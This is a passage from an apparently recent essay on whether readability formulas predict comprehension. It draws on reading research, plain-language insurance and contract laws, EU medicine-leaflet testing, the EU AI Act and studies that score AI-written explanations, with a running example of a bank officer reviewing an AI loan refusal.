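Duffy and U'Ren attribute the results to the different demands of the tasks. A reader who knows the question can skim for the relevant phrase. A reader who doesn't know it has to organise and remember everything that might matter, and familiar words may make that easier. A credit officer who checks a single stated reason against the file is like the first reader. An overseer who reads a long reasoning trace for any sign of trouble is closer to the second, even with the text still in front of her, because she doesn't know in advance what she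 is looking for. Simpler vocabulary might help her if she reads poorly. But a 1978 experiment by Fass and Schumacher, which Duffy and U'Ren cite, suggests that motivation or instructions to process a text more deeply can achieve much of the same effect.

### Harder words

Freebody and Anderson (1981) made texts harder instead of easier in *Effects of Vocabulary Difficulty, Text Cohesion, and Schema Availability on Reading Comprehension*. They took social studies passages for sixth-graders and replaced one content word in four with a rarer synonym. Children who read the harder versions recalled less and wrote poorer summaries, but they were not significantly worse at judging whether test sentences matched the passage. According to Anderson and Davison, vocabulary difficulty accounted for an average of 4% of the variance in comprehension across this and related experiments by Freebody and Anderson,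 which is equivalent to a correlation of .2.

Freebody and Anderson suspect that many readers skip a word they don't know. This does little harm to comprehension when the rest of the passage makes the meaning clear, but much more when a test question depends on that word. One passage said that people had used windmills for centuries to grind grain. Of the children who read "grind", 62% correctly accepted a test sentence about windmills crushing grain, compared with 44% of those who read "pulverize".

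An explanation of a loan decision may well depend on one difficult word, such as "lien" in "The model denied the loan because of a lien". An officer who did not know that a lien is a creditor's legal claim on property would not learn from this sentence why the loan was denied. The formulas treat "lien" as an easy word because it is short.

Difficult words affect ease of reading more than they affect comprehension. Bruner, in *The Role of Text Vocabulary*, gave 78 first-graders six short stories at the same school reading level but with rarer or more common words. Vocabulary difficulty accounted for 21% of the differences between texts in reading speed and only 1% of the differences in comprehension.

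### Cutting out "because"

Connecting words make sentences longer, so an editor who wants a lower grade-level score has a reason to remove them. Anderson and Davison use two short sentences to show how this can obscure the meaning: "I moved the switch. The lights went off." Most readers will assume that moving the switch turned off the lights. But the lights could have failed first, and the speaker could have moved the switch to turn them back on.

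"The lights went off because I moved the switch" and "I moved the switch because the lights went off" describe opposite causes, and both have a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 1.0. Removing "because" and splitting either one into two short sentences lowers the grade to −2.2. The split version scores about three grades easier, but the reader has to guess which event caused the other.

The same edit would turn "The model denied the loan because the income was low" into "The model denied the loan. The income was low." The grade falls from 4.8 to 1.9. A reader would probably still assume the low income was the reason, but the edit has removed that claim, which was the only one about the model's reasoning and the one an overseer most needs to question. Both remaining sentences would be true even if the model had denied the loan because of the applicant's postcode.

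Anderson and Davison report a 1984 experiment by Irwin and Pulver on sentences like these, in which either event could plausibly have caused the other. Schoolchildren and college students understood the relationship better when a conjunction made it explicit, even though the conjunction lengthened the sentence. Weak readers had no more trouble with the longer sentences than good readers did. The younger children found sentences that began with "because" difficult.

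Shorter sentences may have failed to help the Navy recruits partly because splitting sentences removed connections between ideas. One of Duffy and U'Ren's passages describes Spanish soldiers slipping out of a city at night. In the original, the soldiers might well have congratulated themselves on escaping an attack. The version with shorter sentences puts the congratulation and the escape in separate sentences, so readers have to infer that the escape was the reason for the congratulation. The soldiers in the original also only imagine an enemy about to attack. In the rewritten version, "The enemy looked ready to spring upon them" is a separate sentence and reads as fact until the next sentence corrects it. Splitting sentences in an AI explanation could similarly make the system seem to assert something it had only considered.

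The evidence that connections matter is mixed. Freebody and Anderson also varied how explicitly their passages linked one idea to the next, by removing connectives and replacing repeated nouns with pronouns. This had no significant overall effect on recall, summaries or sentence judgments. They suggest that readers usually supply the missing links themselves, with some effort.

There was one striking exception, again in the windmill passage, which contrasted windmills' traditional uses with recent ones. When the passage marked the contrast with "but now", 74% of children correctly judged a test sentence about windmills' recent uses, compared with only 39% when it had "and" instead. Freebody and Anderson found this by examining the test items afterwards, so it illustrates how a missing connective can mislead readers but does not show how often this happens.

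Larger revisions have produced clearer benefits. In *Improving the Comprehensibility of Stories*, Beck, McKeown and colleagues (1984) revised two stories from school reading books. According to Anderson and Davison, they replaced unclear pronouns, clarified concepts that children might not know and made the links between parts of the story explicit. Both skilled and less skilled third-graders recalled more of the central events from the revised stories, although the Fry readability scale rated these a grade harder. *Revising Social Studies Text from a Text-Processing Perspective* (Beck, 1991) describes similar revisions to fifth-grade textbooks. Pupils recalled more from the revised texts and answered more questions correctly. Both sets of revisions changed several things at once, so they cannot show how much the explicit links alone contributed. The story revisions show, however, that a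 text can become easier to understand while its readability score gets worse.

### Readers who know little and readers who know a lot

Spelling out the connections in a text helps readers who know little about the subject but can hinder those who know a lot. McNamara and Kintsch, who found this in 1996, explain it by how actively people read. Knowledgeable readers fill gaps in a text from what they already know, and this effort gives them a richer situation model. If the text leaves no gaps, they can read more passively. Novices lack the knowledge to fill gaps, so a text that has them leaves novices with loosely related statements. The advantage of gaps for knowledgeable readers should therefore appear mainly on questions that require inference or problem solving, and less in recall of what the text stated.

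*Designing learnable texts* (1999), a review of experiments on a revision method based on Kintsch's theory, reports that adding missing connections improved learning most for readers who lacked knowledge of the subject, skill at making inferences or motivation. *Learning from History Text* (Voss and Silfies, 1996) compared a text that spelled out the causes of events with one that did not. How much people learned depended on their reading skill when the causes were explicit, and on how much they already knew when the causes were implicit.

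The best explanation may therefore differ for lay and expert overseers. A member of the public on a bank's appeals panel probably needs a text that defines its terms and states how each fact led to the refusal, while an experienced credit officer could follow a much shorter one. A readability score can't show which version suits which reader, and relying on it might well mean choosing the short version for both.

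It would be risky to conclude that experts should get explanations with gaps. McNamara and Kintsch studied people learning about a subject, where a knowledgeable reader's guesses are often correct. In an explanation of an AI system's decision, the missing steps are facts about the system. A loan officer who fills them in from her knowledge of lending is working out why she would have refused the loan, but the system may have refused it for another reason. She would then find the explanation more convincing than a novice would, but understand the system no better.

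Readers who already know a topic can also seem to have understood a text that they hardly used. In their second experiment, Freebody and Anderson wrote matching passages on familiar and unfamiliar topics, such as shopping at a supermarket and attending a village ceremony in New Guinea. Children judged an average of 8.7 test sentences correctly for familiar topics and 5.9 for unfamiliar ones. Vocabulary difficulty made much less difference, with averages of 7.7 for easy words and 7.0 for difficult ones. But some of the advantage of familiar topics came from test sentences that children could judge without reading the passage. For example, 40 of the 41 children who read about supermarkets rejected the statement that shoppers pay twice for everything, which anyone who had been shopping would know was false. A credit officer could likewise answer many questions about a refusal from experience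 alone.

In the same experiment, Freebody and Anderson found no overall sign, on any of their three measures, that difficult words did less harm when the topic was familiar. They had expected this effect because children could guess the meaning of words when they knew the topic. The result is some evidence that knowledge does not simply make up for difficult wording, so an expert may still benefit from familiar words, even if she does not need every connection spelled out.

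### Rewrites that did help

Some recent experiments have found that simplified texts improve comprehension. The largest, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025), tested rewrites by Google's Gemini models on 4,563 adults, none of whom reported a background in the subject they read about. The 31 texts covered medicine, law, finance and other fields. People who read the originals answered 44.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 48.2% for people who read the simplified versions. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for biomedical research articles and 5.5 points for finance. Unlike the Navy recruits, these readers benefited whether or not they could look back at the text.

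This is good evidence that rewriting can help lay readers with specialist prose, but the rewrites did much more than shorten words and sentences. The question with the largest gain, 38 percentage points, was about a lung disease. Gemini added explanations to that passage that emphysema damages the air sacs in the lungs and that fibrosis is scarring, which lengthened it from 90 words to 115. Guidroz and colleagues chose not to rely on the Flesch-Kincaid score while developing the system, because changes in the score had only a limited correlation with people's ratings of how easy the texts were. They instead used another model's readability ratings and subtracted penalties for lost, added or distorted information.

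Even with those penalties, the rewrite of the passage on lung disease introduced an error. The original calls the condition "increasingly recognized", meaning that doctors identify it more often, while the rewrite says it is becoming more common. The question about what happens to patients' lungs could not reveal this error. An overseer who read only the simplified text might score well on a comprehension test and still form a false belief. Readers' confidence improved in more subject areas than their accuracy did, and Guidroz and colleagues warn against treating gains in confidence as gains in comprehension.

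The benefit was smaller for news articles, which are easier to begin with. In *The Effect of Text Simplification on Reading Fluency and Reading Comprehension*, Gruteke Klein, Shubi and colleagues (2025) tested 180 native English speakers on the original and simplified *Guardian* articles from their eye-tracking research, asking one question after each paragraph. Accuracy rose from 80.0% on the original texts to 82.4% on the simplified ones. Reading fluency, as measured by eye-tracking, improved significantly for 42% of participants, but comprehension improved significantly for only 2%.

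Each person answered only 27 questions on each kind of text, too few to detect a small individual gain, so the 2% figure does not show that almost nobody benefited. Four significant results among 180 people is also about what chance alone would produce, and the average gain, which is small, is better evidence.

Gruteke Klein and colleagues also found that people with the lowest comprehension of the original paragraphs gained the most, with a correlation of magnitude .66. This fits the Navy's result for weak readers, but part of the correlation is probably a statistical artefact. Someone who scored low on the original paragraphs through bad luck would probably do better on the simplified ones whatever their wording. Measuring reading ability on a separate test, as Duffy and U'Ren did, avoids this problem.

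The teachers who simplified the *Guardian* articles did not use a readability formula, so neither of these 2025 studies shows that a writer can improve comprehension by aiming for a particular score.

### Writing to the formula

Klare warned writers not to "write to the formula" by shortening words and sentences just to improve the score. He advised them to look for familiar, concrete words, which will usually be short, and to use the formula afterwards as a check. On this view, an experiment in which a rewrite improves the score but not understanding is evidence against misusing the formulas, but not against their value as predictors.

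Duffy and U'Ren's correlations partly support Klare, because the scores predicted which passages recruits would find harder. But Duffy and U'Ren had tried to follow his advice by using guidelines for readable writing, and comprehension still barely improved. Klare's defenders could reply that a rule against any sentence with more than two phrases is almost as mechanical as the formula itself. The choppy passage about the Spaniards seems to support this reply, since a more sensitive writer might have kept the connections that the rule removed.

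Such a defence is not much use to an organisation that sets a target score, because a careful revision and a mechanical one can both reach grade 8. Developers can also build the target into an AI system. *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification* (2025) mentions a text-simplification model from 2023 whose developers included the Flesch-Kincaid grade in its loss, the quantity that training is designed to reduce. They limited the grade to a range of 4 to 20, so going below fourth grade did not lower this part of the loss any further. Above that level, replacing "because" with a full stop still lowers it.

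## Plain-language law: score thresholds and tests on readers

American states began writing target readability scores into law in the late 1970s so that people could read their insurance policies and loan agreements. A regulator can check a score without testing the text on readers. Other lawmakers required clear writing without saying how to measure it, and the EU made drug companies test their leaflets on patients.

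### Insurance policies and the score of 40

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together the states' insurance regulators, published a model act in 1978 for states to copy. It set a minimum Flesch Reading Ease of 40 for life and health policies, below Flesch's own minimum of 60 for plain English. Benson (1985), a law professor who supported the formulas, reports that at least 17 states had adopted the Flesch scale for insurance policies. NAIC's *Readability Requirements* (2025), a chart of the states' current rules, shows that 40 is still a common minimum. Connecticut and Florida require 45, while Alabama, Idaho and Illinois have no provision.

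Colorado requires a score of at least 50 or a grade level no higher than ten, and lets several kinds of insurers report either figure. A policy can meet one limit but not the other. For example, a policy that scores exactly 50 with sentences averaging 20 words has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of about 11.3.

The counting rules also affect whether a policy passes. Under the West Virginia Legislature's 1981 *Minimum policy language simplification standards*, a semicolon or colon ends a sentence, and Flesch's own instructions allow this too. A 48-word exclusion clause that averages 1.5 syllables per word and is divided into four equal parts by semicolons scores 31.2 if counted as one sentence, well short of 40. Counted as four sentences, the same clause scores 67.8, which Flesch would have called plain English.

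West Virginia's count also leaves out medical terms, wording that other laws require, and any words that the policy defines. The insurer must identify these words and certify that they qualify. The exclusion is partly reasonable, because an insurer cannot shorten the name of a disease, but the excluded words may be the ones a customer most needs to understand. Suppose a policy promises, "We will pay you for each day of a Hospital Stay," and defines a Hospital Stay as one of more than thirty days. Someone who spends a week in hospital will probably expect money and get none. The promise would score as easy to read on any formula, but it misleads because the policy gives an ordinary phrase an unusual meaning.

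Insurance Journal (2019) called this neglect of content the biggest problem with readability statutes. It quoted Florida's, under which a policy "is deemed readable" if it scores at least 45 and meets a short list of other requirements. A policy that met them would still be legally readable if evidence showed that customers misread it. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC Takes on Readability of Insurance Policies* reported that, according to Maryland's acting insurance commissioner, even her own staff struggled to decipher the water-damage provisions in home insurance contracts.

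Benson defended the scores by comparing them to a thermometer, which shows that someone is ill but not how to cure him. He thought small differences in the middle of the scale meant little, but a score far off the bottom was informative. His example was an extract from a federal ethics statute that scored minus 219. He gave cloze tests on this extract and several other texts to 100 non-lawyers, most of them well educated, and to 90 law students. The non-lawyers filled in 39.2% of the statute's blanks correctly, compared with 48.7% for a newspaper article. The law students got 55.7% right for the statute and 55.4% for the newspaper article.

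So the very low score was a good warning about lay readers but did not predict how law students would do. Non-lawyers also did nearly as well (46.1%) on a hospital consent form that scored 12 as on the newspaper. Still, Benson's argument makes a minimum score easier to defend for rejecting texts than for approving them. A bank could reasonably send back an explanation that scored minus 219 for rewriting, but it would learn much less from a score of 45.

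### Connecticut's consumer contracts

The Connecticut General Assembly set its own numerical limits for consumer contracts made after June 1980, including loans of up to $25,000. Sentences must average fewer than 22 words, and words must average fewer than 1.55 syllables. A contract at both limits would have a Reading Ease of about 53 and a grade level of about 11. No sentence may exceed 50 words, so a drafter can't offset one very long exclusion with many short sentences. A semicolon counts as the end of a sentence only within a list, so semicolons are less useful to drafters than in West Virginia. If any item in the list is not a full sentence, the whole list counts as part of the sentence that introduces it.

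These limits belong to a set of eleven "objective tests", most of the others covering paragraphs, type size and white space. A contract that meets all eleven is in plain language. One that doesn't can still qualify by substantially complying with nine general tests, one of which requires clear and coherent writing and organisation. The objective tests have no such requirement, so a lender could put short, simple sentences in a confusing order and still comply.

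A lender could also mislead borrowers in perfectly good order. For example:

"We charge no fee if you pay off the loan early. You pay the full amount set out in Part 9."

These two sentences average 10.5 words, with about 1.1 syllables per word, and their Reading Ease is 103.5. If Part 9 sets out the sum borrowed plus all the interest for the full five years, a borrower who pays the loan off after one year saves nothing, although the first sentence suggests that she would. Both sentences are true, and they lower the contract's averages.

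The penalties are small. A consumer can recover $100 from a lender that breaks the law, plus up to $100 in lawyer's fees, and the contract remains enforceable. A lender that relied on the general tests owes no damages if it tried in good faith to meet them. A lender can also comply fully without changing the terms of the loan. Danet, in *Language in the Legal Process*, makes this point about the plain-English movement and adds that customers can rarely negotiate a standard contract and often don't read it.

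### Laws that require clarity without a number

New York's statute on consumer agreements, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Obligations Law Section 5-702*, requires them to be written clearly and coherently, using "words with common and every day meanings". Danet objected that the law gave no criteria for either requirement. The federal Plain Writing Act of 2010 is similarly general, defining plain writing as "clear, concise, well-organized" and consistent with other good practice for the subject and audience. Federal agencies must write this way in documents that people need to claim benefits, pay taxes or comply with federal rules, although the regulations themselves are exempt. Agencies must also train staff and report on compliance. But the Act rules out court review, so someone who cannot understand an agency's letter has no remedy under it.

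ISO 24495-1, a voluntary international standard published in 2023, defines plain language by its effect on readers. A document is in plain language if the people it is meant for can easily find the information they need, understand it and use it. An explanation of a loan refusal could therefore have short sentences and still fail because the officer couldn't find the reason in it. The standard advises writers to evaluate documents with readers, but doesn't specify how many readers must succeed.

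Courts applying a general standard still need evidence, and in the United States that evidence has often been a readability score. A 1974 California law required the explanatory analyses in ballot papers to be easy for the average voter to understand. One of the law's drafters later sued to enforce it. According to Benson, the suit relied largely on readability formulas, which implied that as much as 83% of the state's population had too little schooling to follow the descriptions. The officials replied that the formulas were "invalid, makeshift devices". The plaintiffs' figure came from comparing the texts' grade levels with people's years of schooling, not from testing voters on the descriptions. Sirico (2007), in *Readability Studies*, warned that relying on such scores could compromise legal decisions.

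California's rule for disability insurance is closer to what an overseer needs. As the NAIC chart summarises it, the state's insurance commissioner must refuse any policy containing a provision that is unintelligible, ambiguous or "likely to mislead" the person offered it. Insurers must also file a Flesch score, but the commissioner has to judge the meaning. Under this rule, the regulator could catch the promise about Hospital Stays if someone there read the definitions and considered what a customer would assume.

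### What made jury instructions hard

Judges in the United States read jurors instructions on the law they must apply. Robert Charrow, a lawyer, and Veda Charrow, a linguist, tested how well people understand these instructions in *Making Legal Language Understandable* (1979). They used 14 standard California instructions for civil trials and 35 people called for jury duty in Maryland. Each person heard about a lawsuit over a car accident, listened to a recording of each instruction twice, and then explained it in their own words. The Charrows' main measure counted only the essential points, and people got 54% of them right.

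The Charrows then rewrote the instructions and tested 48 more jurors in two groups. Each group heard seven original instructions and seven rewritten ones. Jurors correctly explained 45% of the essential points in the originals and 59% in the rewrites.

According to Danet's summary, sentence length accounted for only 1.7% of the variation in scores, although the 44 sentences in the original instructions ranged from 7 to 72 words. Jurors did worst where a phrase was in an odd place in the sentence, with 24% correct, and moving these phrases to more natural positions helped a great deal. They also struggled with nouns made from verbs, such as "performance" for "perform". Reducing the number of clauses inside other clauses sharply improved understanding of sentences that had three or more of them. Passive verbs did little harm except in subordinate clauses. Jurors understood only 34% of the difficult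 terms in the first experiment, and replacing 17 difficult terms raised the average for these items to 50%.

Benson disputed the finding on sentence length. He calculated that the rewrites had shortened sentences by 36% on average, and that understanding had improved for every rewritten instruction. Shorter sentences may therefore have helped. But removing an embedded clause usually shortens a sentence too, so his figures can't separate the effects of the two changes.

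According to Anderson and Davison, the Charrows tested two kinds of rewrite with jurors. One used simpler words and shorter sentences to improve the readability score, and jurors recalled it no better than the original and sometimes worse. The other, based on grammar and content, did help. This would be striking evidence against writing to a score, but it is uncertain because the claim about the score-driven version rests on Anderson and Davison's account. Benson's description of the second experiment includes only the originals and one kind of rewrite.

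In their example, the original instruction made it "an essential factor in contributory negligence" that the negligence "contribute as a proximate cause of the injury". The rewrite described a contributorily negligent plaintiff as one who "actually helped cause his own injury, through his own negligence". Each full sentence has 17 words and 32 syllables, counting "actually" as four, so both have a Reading Ease of 30.3. But a juror can tell from the second who did what to whom.

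The rewrites also improved understanding more when the legal ideas were harder, though lawyers might have expected the opposite. The Charrows asked experienced attorneys to rate the difficulty of the ideas separately from the wording. Developers should perhaps try a better explanation before they say that an AI system's reasoning is too technical to explain.

### Getting from 59% to 80%

Benson remarked that nobody would want a trial by jurors who understood 59% of their instructions. A team led by Amiram Elwork achieved higher scores by retesting instructions after rewriting them. The team showed 269 paid volunteers videotaped instructions, gave them written copies, and interviewed each one about what the instructions meant. Average scores rose from 51% and 65% on two sets of original instructions to 80% after one or more rounds of rewriting. Group discussion improved individual jurors'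 understanding only slightly and did not remove serious misunderstandings.

Written copies probably helped people understand jury instructions. Randall (2019) reports later studies in which comprehension rose when people could read the instructions while listening, and when the writers cut passives and legal jargon. *Improving the Ability of Jurors to Comprehend and Apply Criminal Jury Instructions* (1982) attributes misunderstanding partly to how courts present instructions, and also to the instructions' syntax and unfamiliar terms. Readability formulas don't account for whether people read a text or hear it.

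An earlier experiment by Elwork and colleagues shows why a comprehension test needs a comparison group. In 1977 they showed 154 volunteers in Nebraska a mock trial. Those who heard the jury instructions understood the key legal concepts no better than those who heard none. Without that comparison, researchers might credit the instructions for a score of 50% that people could have got from common sense. Rewriting instructions could raise test scores, and according to Danet, Elwork's team found that it also made legally correct verdicts more likely.

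Shortening a text also has risks. Palo Alto University's *Finding a Balance Between Simple and Complex is Key for Jury Instructions* describes research in which mock jurors typically understood 50% to 70% of their instructions, and in which omitting information was associated with more punitive verdicts. Removing a safeguard from a text may well make the rest easier to read.

### Why lawyers find contracts hard too

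In *Poor Writing, Not Specialized Concepts, Drives Processing Difficulty in Legal Language* (2022), Martínez, Mollica and Gibson tested whether legal texts are hard for outsiders because law is a technical subject. They found that contracts contained far more rare jargon, passive verbs, odd capitalisation and centre-embedded clauses than nine other kinds of written and spoken English. A centre-embedded clause interrupts a sentence, so the reader has to hold the beginning in mind until the clause ends. In two experiments with 184 people, readers recalled and understood less of contract extracts that had these features than of versions without them. Centre-embedding reduced recall the most.

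Readability formulas cannot detect centre-embedding. Compare these sentences:

"The rule that the bank that the man sued broke was new."

"The man sued the bank that broke the rule that was new."

The two sentences state the same facts in the same twelve one-syllable words, and both have a Reading Ease of 110.1, but most people will have to read the first one twice. A limit on sentence length would not rule it out either, though such limits make it harder to write the long nested clauses that lawyers favour.

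The legal jargon was often unnecessary. JD Supra argues that a physicist has no more common word for "quark", but a lawyer can write "after the fact" instead of "ex post facto". Similarly, an AI system that explains loan refusals may need the word "lien", but there is less reason for it to use "adverse determination" instead of "refusal".

In *Even Lawyers Do Not Like Legalese* (2023), the same researchers tested lawyers, who, like lay readers, recalled and understood less when the text was in legalese. In a second experiment, lawyers judged simplified contracts to be as enforceable as those in legalese and better overall, and expected clients to be more willing to sign them. MIT mentions a further study by the three researchers, which suggests that legal language has changed very little since the 1970s, when President Nixon called for federal regulations in "layman's terms".

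Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, a critique by a specialist in contract wording, argues that the extracts may have skewed the results on lawyers' attitudes, because the legalese was so old-fashioned that even a traditional lawyer could easily reject it, while the "simple" version kept words a good drafter would avoid. The critique also suggests that the extracts understated the worst effect of legalese, which is confusion about what a contract means. These objections apply more to the findings on lawyers' preferences than to those on recall.

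The result on recall matters most for expert overseers. The laboratory rewriting studies found that expert readers can sometimes learn more from a text that leaves out steps, but this does not mean they benefit from tangled sentences. An experienced credit officer may not need a debt ratio defined, but she would still be better off reading about it in a sentence that doesn't have two others embedded in it.

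### Testing medicine leaflets on patients

By the 2010s, plain-language specialists had largely turned from readability formulas to testing documents on readers. The Center for Plain Language's *Research review finds most readability formulas outdated and overrated* summarises a 2017 review by Karen Schriver, who called testing on readers the gold standard. Giles (2026), in *The Error of Using Readability Formulas for Research and Practice*, found the same resistance to formulas in technical writers' journals going back some 65 years. He cites a 1980 study in which two formulas rated Plato's *Parmenides*, a notoriously difficult dialogue, as suitable for fourth to eighth graders.

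EU law on medicines made reader testing an obligation. A 2004 amendment to the medicines directive, 2001/83/EC, requires the leaflet in each package to reflect consultations with target patient groups, to ensure that it is legible, clear and easy to use. The company must give the results to the regulator. The directive does not prescribe a method, but the European Commission's 2009 guideline on leaflet readability describes one, which works roughly as follows:

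1. The company chooses the points that patients most need to know to use the medicine safely, and writes about 12 to 15 questions on them.
2. It recruits people who might plausibly need the medicine, including some who rarely deal with written documents at work. Doctors and nurses would be unsuitable.
3. It tries out the questions on a handful of people and corrects any that don't work.
4. An interviewer gives each participant the leaflet and asks the questions in a different order from the leaflet's. The participant has to find each answer and then explain it in his or her own words. Some questions describe a situation, such as a missed dose, and ask what the person would do.
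5. After about ten interviews, the company revises any passage that caused trouble and tests the new version on more people, until it has satisfactory results from 20.

The target is for 90% of participants to find each piece of information, and for 90% of those to show that they understand it. Multiplying the two gives 81%, which the guideline treats as 16 people out of 20. The 16 can be different people for each question, but the leaflet must reach the target on each question separately. This is sensible because a patient who knows what the tablets are for and where to store them is still in danger if she has misunderstood the maximum dose.

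Keeping the two percentages separate also helps the company decide what to fix. If only 12 of the 20 people find the warning about alcohol but all 12 understand it, the company should move the warning or give it a heading. If all 20 find it but only 12 understand it, the company should rewrite it. A readability score would not distinguish between these problems.

A common criticism is that 20 people are too few. If only 70% of all patients could find and understand a certain warning, a sample of 20 would still reach the pass mark of 16 about 24% of the time. A fairly good leaflet could also fail by chance. If 90% of patients could handle each item, the leaflet would pass any one question 96% of the time, but it would pass all 15 only about 52% of the time, assuming the results were independent. The test is better at finding faults in a draft than at certifying the finished leaflet, and a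 company that uses it only to get a single pass loses much of the test's value.

The results have been mixed. In a 2017 report to the European Parliament, the Commission concluded that many leaflets were still too complex, particularly for older people and poor readers, and that patients should have more influence on them. Companies can also avoid a full test by showing that a leaflet is similar enough to one that has already passed. The test interview is also easier than real life in one respect, because the interviewer tells people what to look for. A patient at home has to realise that there might be a warning about alcohol before she can search for it, and an overseer reading an AI explanation likewise has to work out what to look for.

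Leaflets also have an advantage over AI explanations because a regulator checks them against the approved description of the medicine. Testers can therefore concentrate on whether patients understand a text that experts have already found accurate. Millions of patients then read the same text, whereas a bank's AI system writes a new explanation for every refusal, and usually nobody has checked that it is faithful before the officer reads it.

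### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains duties of clarity for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness. The bank in the loan example would be a deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. The company that built the system would be the provider.

Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and comprehensible to deployers. They must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, among other things. These requirements concern the manual more than the sentence or two that accompanies each refusal, although the manual must also help the bank interpret the system's output.

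Article 14 requires the provider to enable the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limitations, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse what it recommends. These requirements go well beyond text comprehension and include much of model understanding. Under article 26, the bank must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority.

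Article 86 entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer when a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring systems, has a significant adverse effect on them. The explanations must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

None of these articles sets a test of comprehension, a minimum readability score or a share of readers who must answer questions correctly, and none has an equivalent of the duty to consult patients about a leaflet. Article 14 requires providers to enable understanding, so a provider could argue that it had complied even if a particular officer understood very little. European technical standards could still add more detailed requirements, because the Act presumes that a system complies with its requirements if it follows the relevant published standard. A standard could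 use the leaflet guideline's method or fall back on a readability score.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them. Articles 13 and 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. It is less clear when article 86 starts to apply. It is in a different chapter of the Act, with an original starting date of 2 August 2026, but it covers only systems that count as high-risk under rules that the amendment delayed.

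## Readability scores, length counts and automatic ratings of AI-written text

The EU AI Act does not specify how a provider should show that an explanation is clear. Researchers who need a quick measure usually choose a readability formula. Grossman and Chen (2026), in *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment*, looked for peer-reviewed papers from 2025 that applied an automatic readability measure to any kind of text, and found 337 that used formulas and nine that used language models.

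How much such a score shows about AI-written text depends on what researchers compare it with. Some compare it only with other scores, and others with people's ratings of how hard a text is. Few test comprehension by asking people questions about the text.

### Scores without readers

Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, had five language models write very short summaries of biomedical papers and scored them with seven readability formulas. The models' average Flesch-Kincaid grades ranged from 18.1 to 23.8, compared with 15.3 for summaries written by researchers. Every model's summaries also scored as harder to read than the researchers' on the other six formulas.

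The summaries with the worst grade, by OpenAI's gpt-oss, averaged 38 words per sentence, compared with 22 for the researchers' summaries. At the formula's weight of 0.39 grades per word, this difference accounts for about 6 of the 8.5 grades between them. Lyu and Ke suspect that the models rely too much on jargon, but splitting the sentences would remove most of the gap without removing any jargon. They did not test readers, so their study doesn't show whether a biologist would understand the models' summaries less well.

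*Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (2025) applied three readability formulas to six models' explanations of their judgments about social bias. To check whether the explanations were convincing, the researchers mixed them with fake ones and asked GPT-4 to pick the best. People judged only a random sample of 100.

### What people call readable

Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025), in *Readability Reconsidered*, compared readability scores with people's judgments. Their AI-written texts came from *ELI-Why* (2025), a collection of GPT-4's answers to 299 "why" questions at elementary school, high school and graduate levels. Three people read each of the 897 explanations, chose the level they thought it suited and gave a reason. The majority choice became the explanation's label.

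Belem and colleagues sorted the reasons people gave for 90 explanations, 30 from each level. Wording was the most common reason, as in "Words like adherence are too advanced for elementary school". People also mentioned sentence structure and the amount of detail. Examples and analogies came up mostly for elementary explanations, and one comment described the examples as "what you'd say to a toddler". For the higher levels, people often pointed to the curriculum, saying, for instance, that students would meet the concept in undergraduate chemistry. A readability formula captures some of the wording and sentence structure, but it doesn't measure whether an analogy helps or when schools teach a concept.

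These readers judged the explanations on behalf of other people. An adult's judgment that an explanation would suit a young child does not show that a child would understand it, or even that the adult did.

Belem and colleagues then tested more than a dozen counts and formulas, along with six model-based measures, on GPT-4's explanations and four collections of human-written text. For three of the model-based measures, they asked the language model Llama 3.3 to rate each text, either by choosing one of the three levels or by giving a score up to 100. They measured agreement with the labels by Kendall's tau, which is the share of text pairs that the measure and the labels rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, adjusted for ties. In the table, 1 would mean that a measure ranked the texts exactly as the labels did, and 0 that it had no relationship to them.

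| Measure | GPT-4's explanations | Explanations curated by people | Summaries of scientific papers | General excerpts | School science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | .46 | .15 | .16 | .06 | .28 |
| Words per sentence | .21 | .40 | −.15 | .25 | .39 |
| Number of difficult words | .45 | .46 | .26 | .40 | .48 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | .35 | .58 | .32 | .37 | .36 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | .37 | .58 | .15 | .36 | .40 |
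| Llama choosing a level, without examples | .49 | .73 | .57 | .50 | .60 |
| Llama scoring up to 100 | .53 | .68 | .56 | .59 | .52 |

On GPT-4's explanations, word count worked almost as well as Llama's best rating and better than either Flesch formula. Belem and colleagues attribute this to length bias, since GPT-4 tended to write longer explanations for advanced readers. On human-curated explanations, the correlation for word count fell to .15, which was not significant at the 1% level. Length may therefore seem a good measure of difficulty for one AI system but stop working when the developer changes the model or its instructions.

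On the summaries of scientific papers, Reading Ease agreed with the labels about twice as well as the Flesch-Kincaid grade. Both formulas use the same two averages but weight them differently. Relative to syllables, the grade formula gives sentence length nearly three times as much weight as Reading Ease does, and the easier summaries in this collection tended, if anything, to have longer sentences.

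Llama's ratings did best overall, but not all the labels were readers' judgments. For the scientific summaries and school science, the labels were the levels the writers had aimed at, so a high correlation there shows only that Llama can recognise the intended audience. None of the labels came from a comprehension test.

One model-based measure, a small model trained to rate how clear, coherent and easy to read a text is, did worse than any formula, with a correlation of zero on both sets of explanations. Belem and colleagues suggest that it gave most texts the same rating because nearly all of them were clear and coherent. Even if those ratings were accurate, they might not help anyone find the harder texts.

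Llama's scores out of 100 were also flawed because numbers and names lowered them. An explanation that gave a loan applicant's exact income and debt might therefore score worse than one that left them out, even though a credit officer needs those figures to check the decision.

### Improving the model's ratings

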